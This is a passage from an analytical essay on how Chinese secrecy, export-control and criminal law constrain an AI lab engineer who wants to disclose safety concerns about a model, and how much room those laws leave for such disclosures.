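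| Technology export catalogue | A listed technology leaves China through trade, investment or cooperation | Exporters; unclear for unpaid individuals | No general exclusion now; the draft excludes technology already public | None for AI |
| Article 111 of the Criminal Law | A state secret or intelligence goes to a foreign party | Anyone in China, and Chinese citizens abroad | Information already public is not intelligence | None |
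| Software vulnerability rules | Someone finds a flaw that its maker hasn't dealt with | People who look for and publish flaws | Eases the limits once the flaw is lawfully public | Warning the maker |

The laws also measure sensitivity in different ways. Trade secret law depends on what a rival could gain, and the export lists depend mostly on what a recipient could build or do, so removing the code and training details makes a disclosure much safer under both. Removing them helps less under secrecy law and Article 111, which depend on harm to the state, because a single sentence can cause that harm if it reveals that officials ignored a danger.

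Publishing a finding can make it lawful for a colleague to discuss it later, but under every rule in the table, the person who first disclosed it has to rely on what was public before they did so.

None of the rules makes the warning's accuracy a defence. A correct report that the model finds serious flaws could harm national security more than a mistaken one, and so more clearly count as intelligence.

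### How much room is left

The laws arguably leave real room for safety disclosures. In the original example, the engineer may give the whole file to a manager and most of it to a regulator, the people who can delay a release. The prohibited disclosures involve code and training details, which labs elsewhere also guard. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who report suspected crimes to officials in confidence, but has no similar protection for sending trade secrets to a newspaper.

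Officials have also tried to limit the export controls. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with state television, says MOFCOM spent longer explaining what the draft doesn't cover than what it does. The account is close to the government, but the list of exclusions supports this. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026), Leonhard Xu of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics says an export control is usually not a ban. No AI employee is known to have been prosecuted for warning about a model.

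In the example, the managers and the ministry already know about the danger. The engineer may lawfully tell them again, but neither has to act. Another regulator might act, but the right to report to officials helps least when officials have already examined the danger and accepted it.

Vagueness alone can deter people, even if no one is convicted. Before sending a warning abroad, the engineer can't read every list of secrets, can't know how the secrecy administration would appraise the finding, and can't ask without revealing it. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of a five-year sentence at one in a hundred. That averages out to about 18 days in prison, not counting a likely dismissal, an investigation or an exit ban. Most of the benefit would go to strangers, so many reasonable people would stay silent, even if a court would have acquitted them.

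Specialists also find the rules hard to apply. China Money Network reports that Xu thinks the draft's implications will take time to assess. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at BZW Law Firm, says the registration duty covers more than traditional technology transfers. According to Yuyuan Tantian, companies that took part in the consultation want to know whether clearer operating guidance will follow. An engineer has no legal department to help interpret the rules, and their employer has good reason to forbid more than the law does.

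This argument calls for caution. Vague laws also give officials room to let a harmless warning pass, and their effect on employees is hard to separate from the ordinary fear of losing a job, which keeps people quiet in countries with much clearer laws.

The lack of protection against dismissal probably deters people from reporting to a regulator more than legal vagueness does, since the law on the report itself is fairly clear. Vagueness matters much more for a warning sent abroad without technical content, because the definition of intelligence has no obvious boundary and the penalty is prison. MOFCOM could publish an answer confirming that such warnings are not exports, but that is the easier question. Only the courts, the legislature or the secrecy authorities could say whether they are intelligence.
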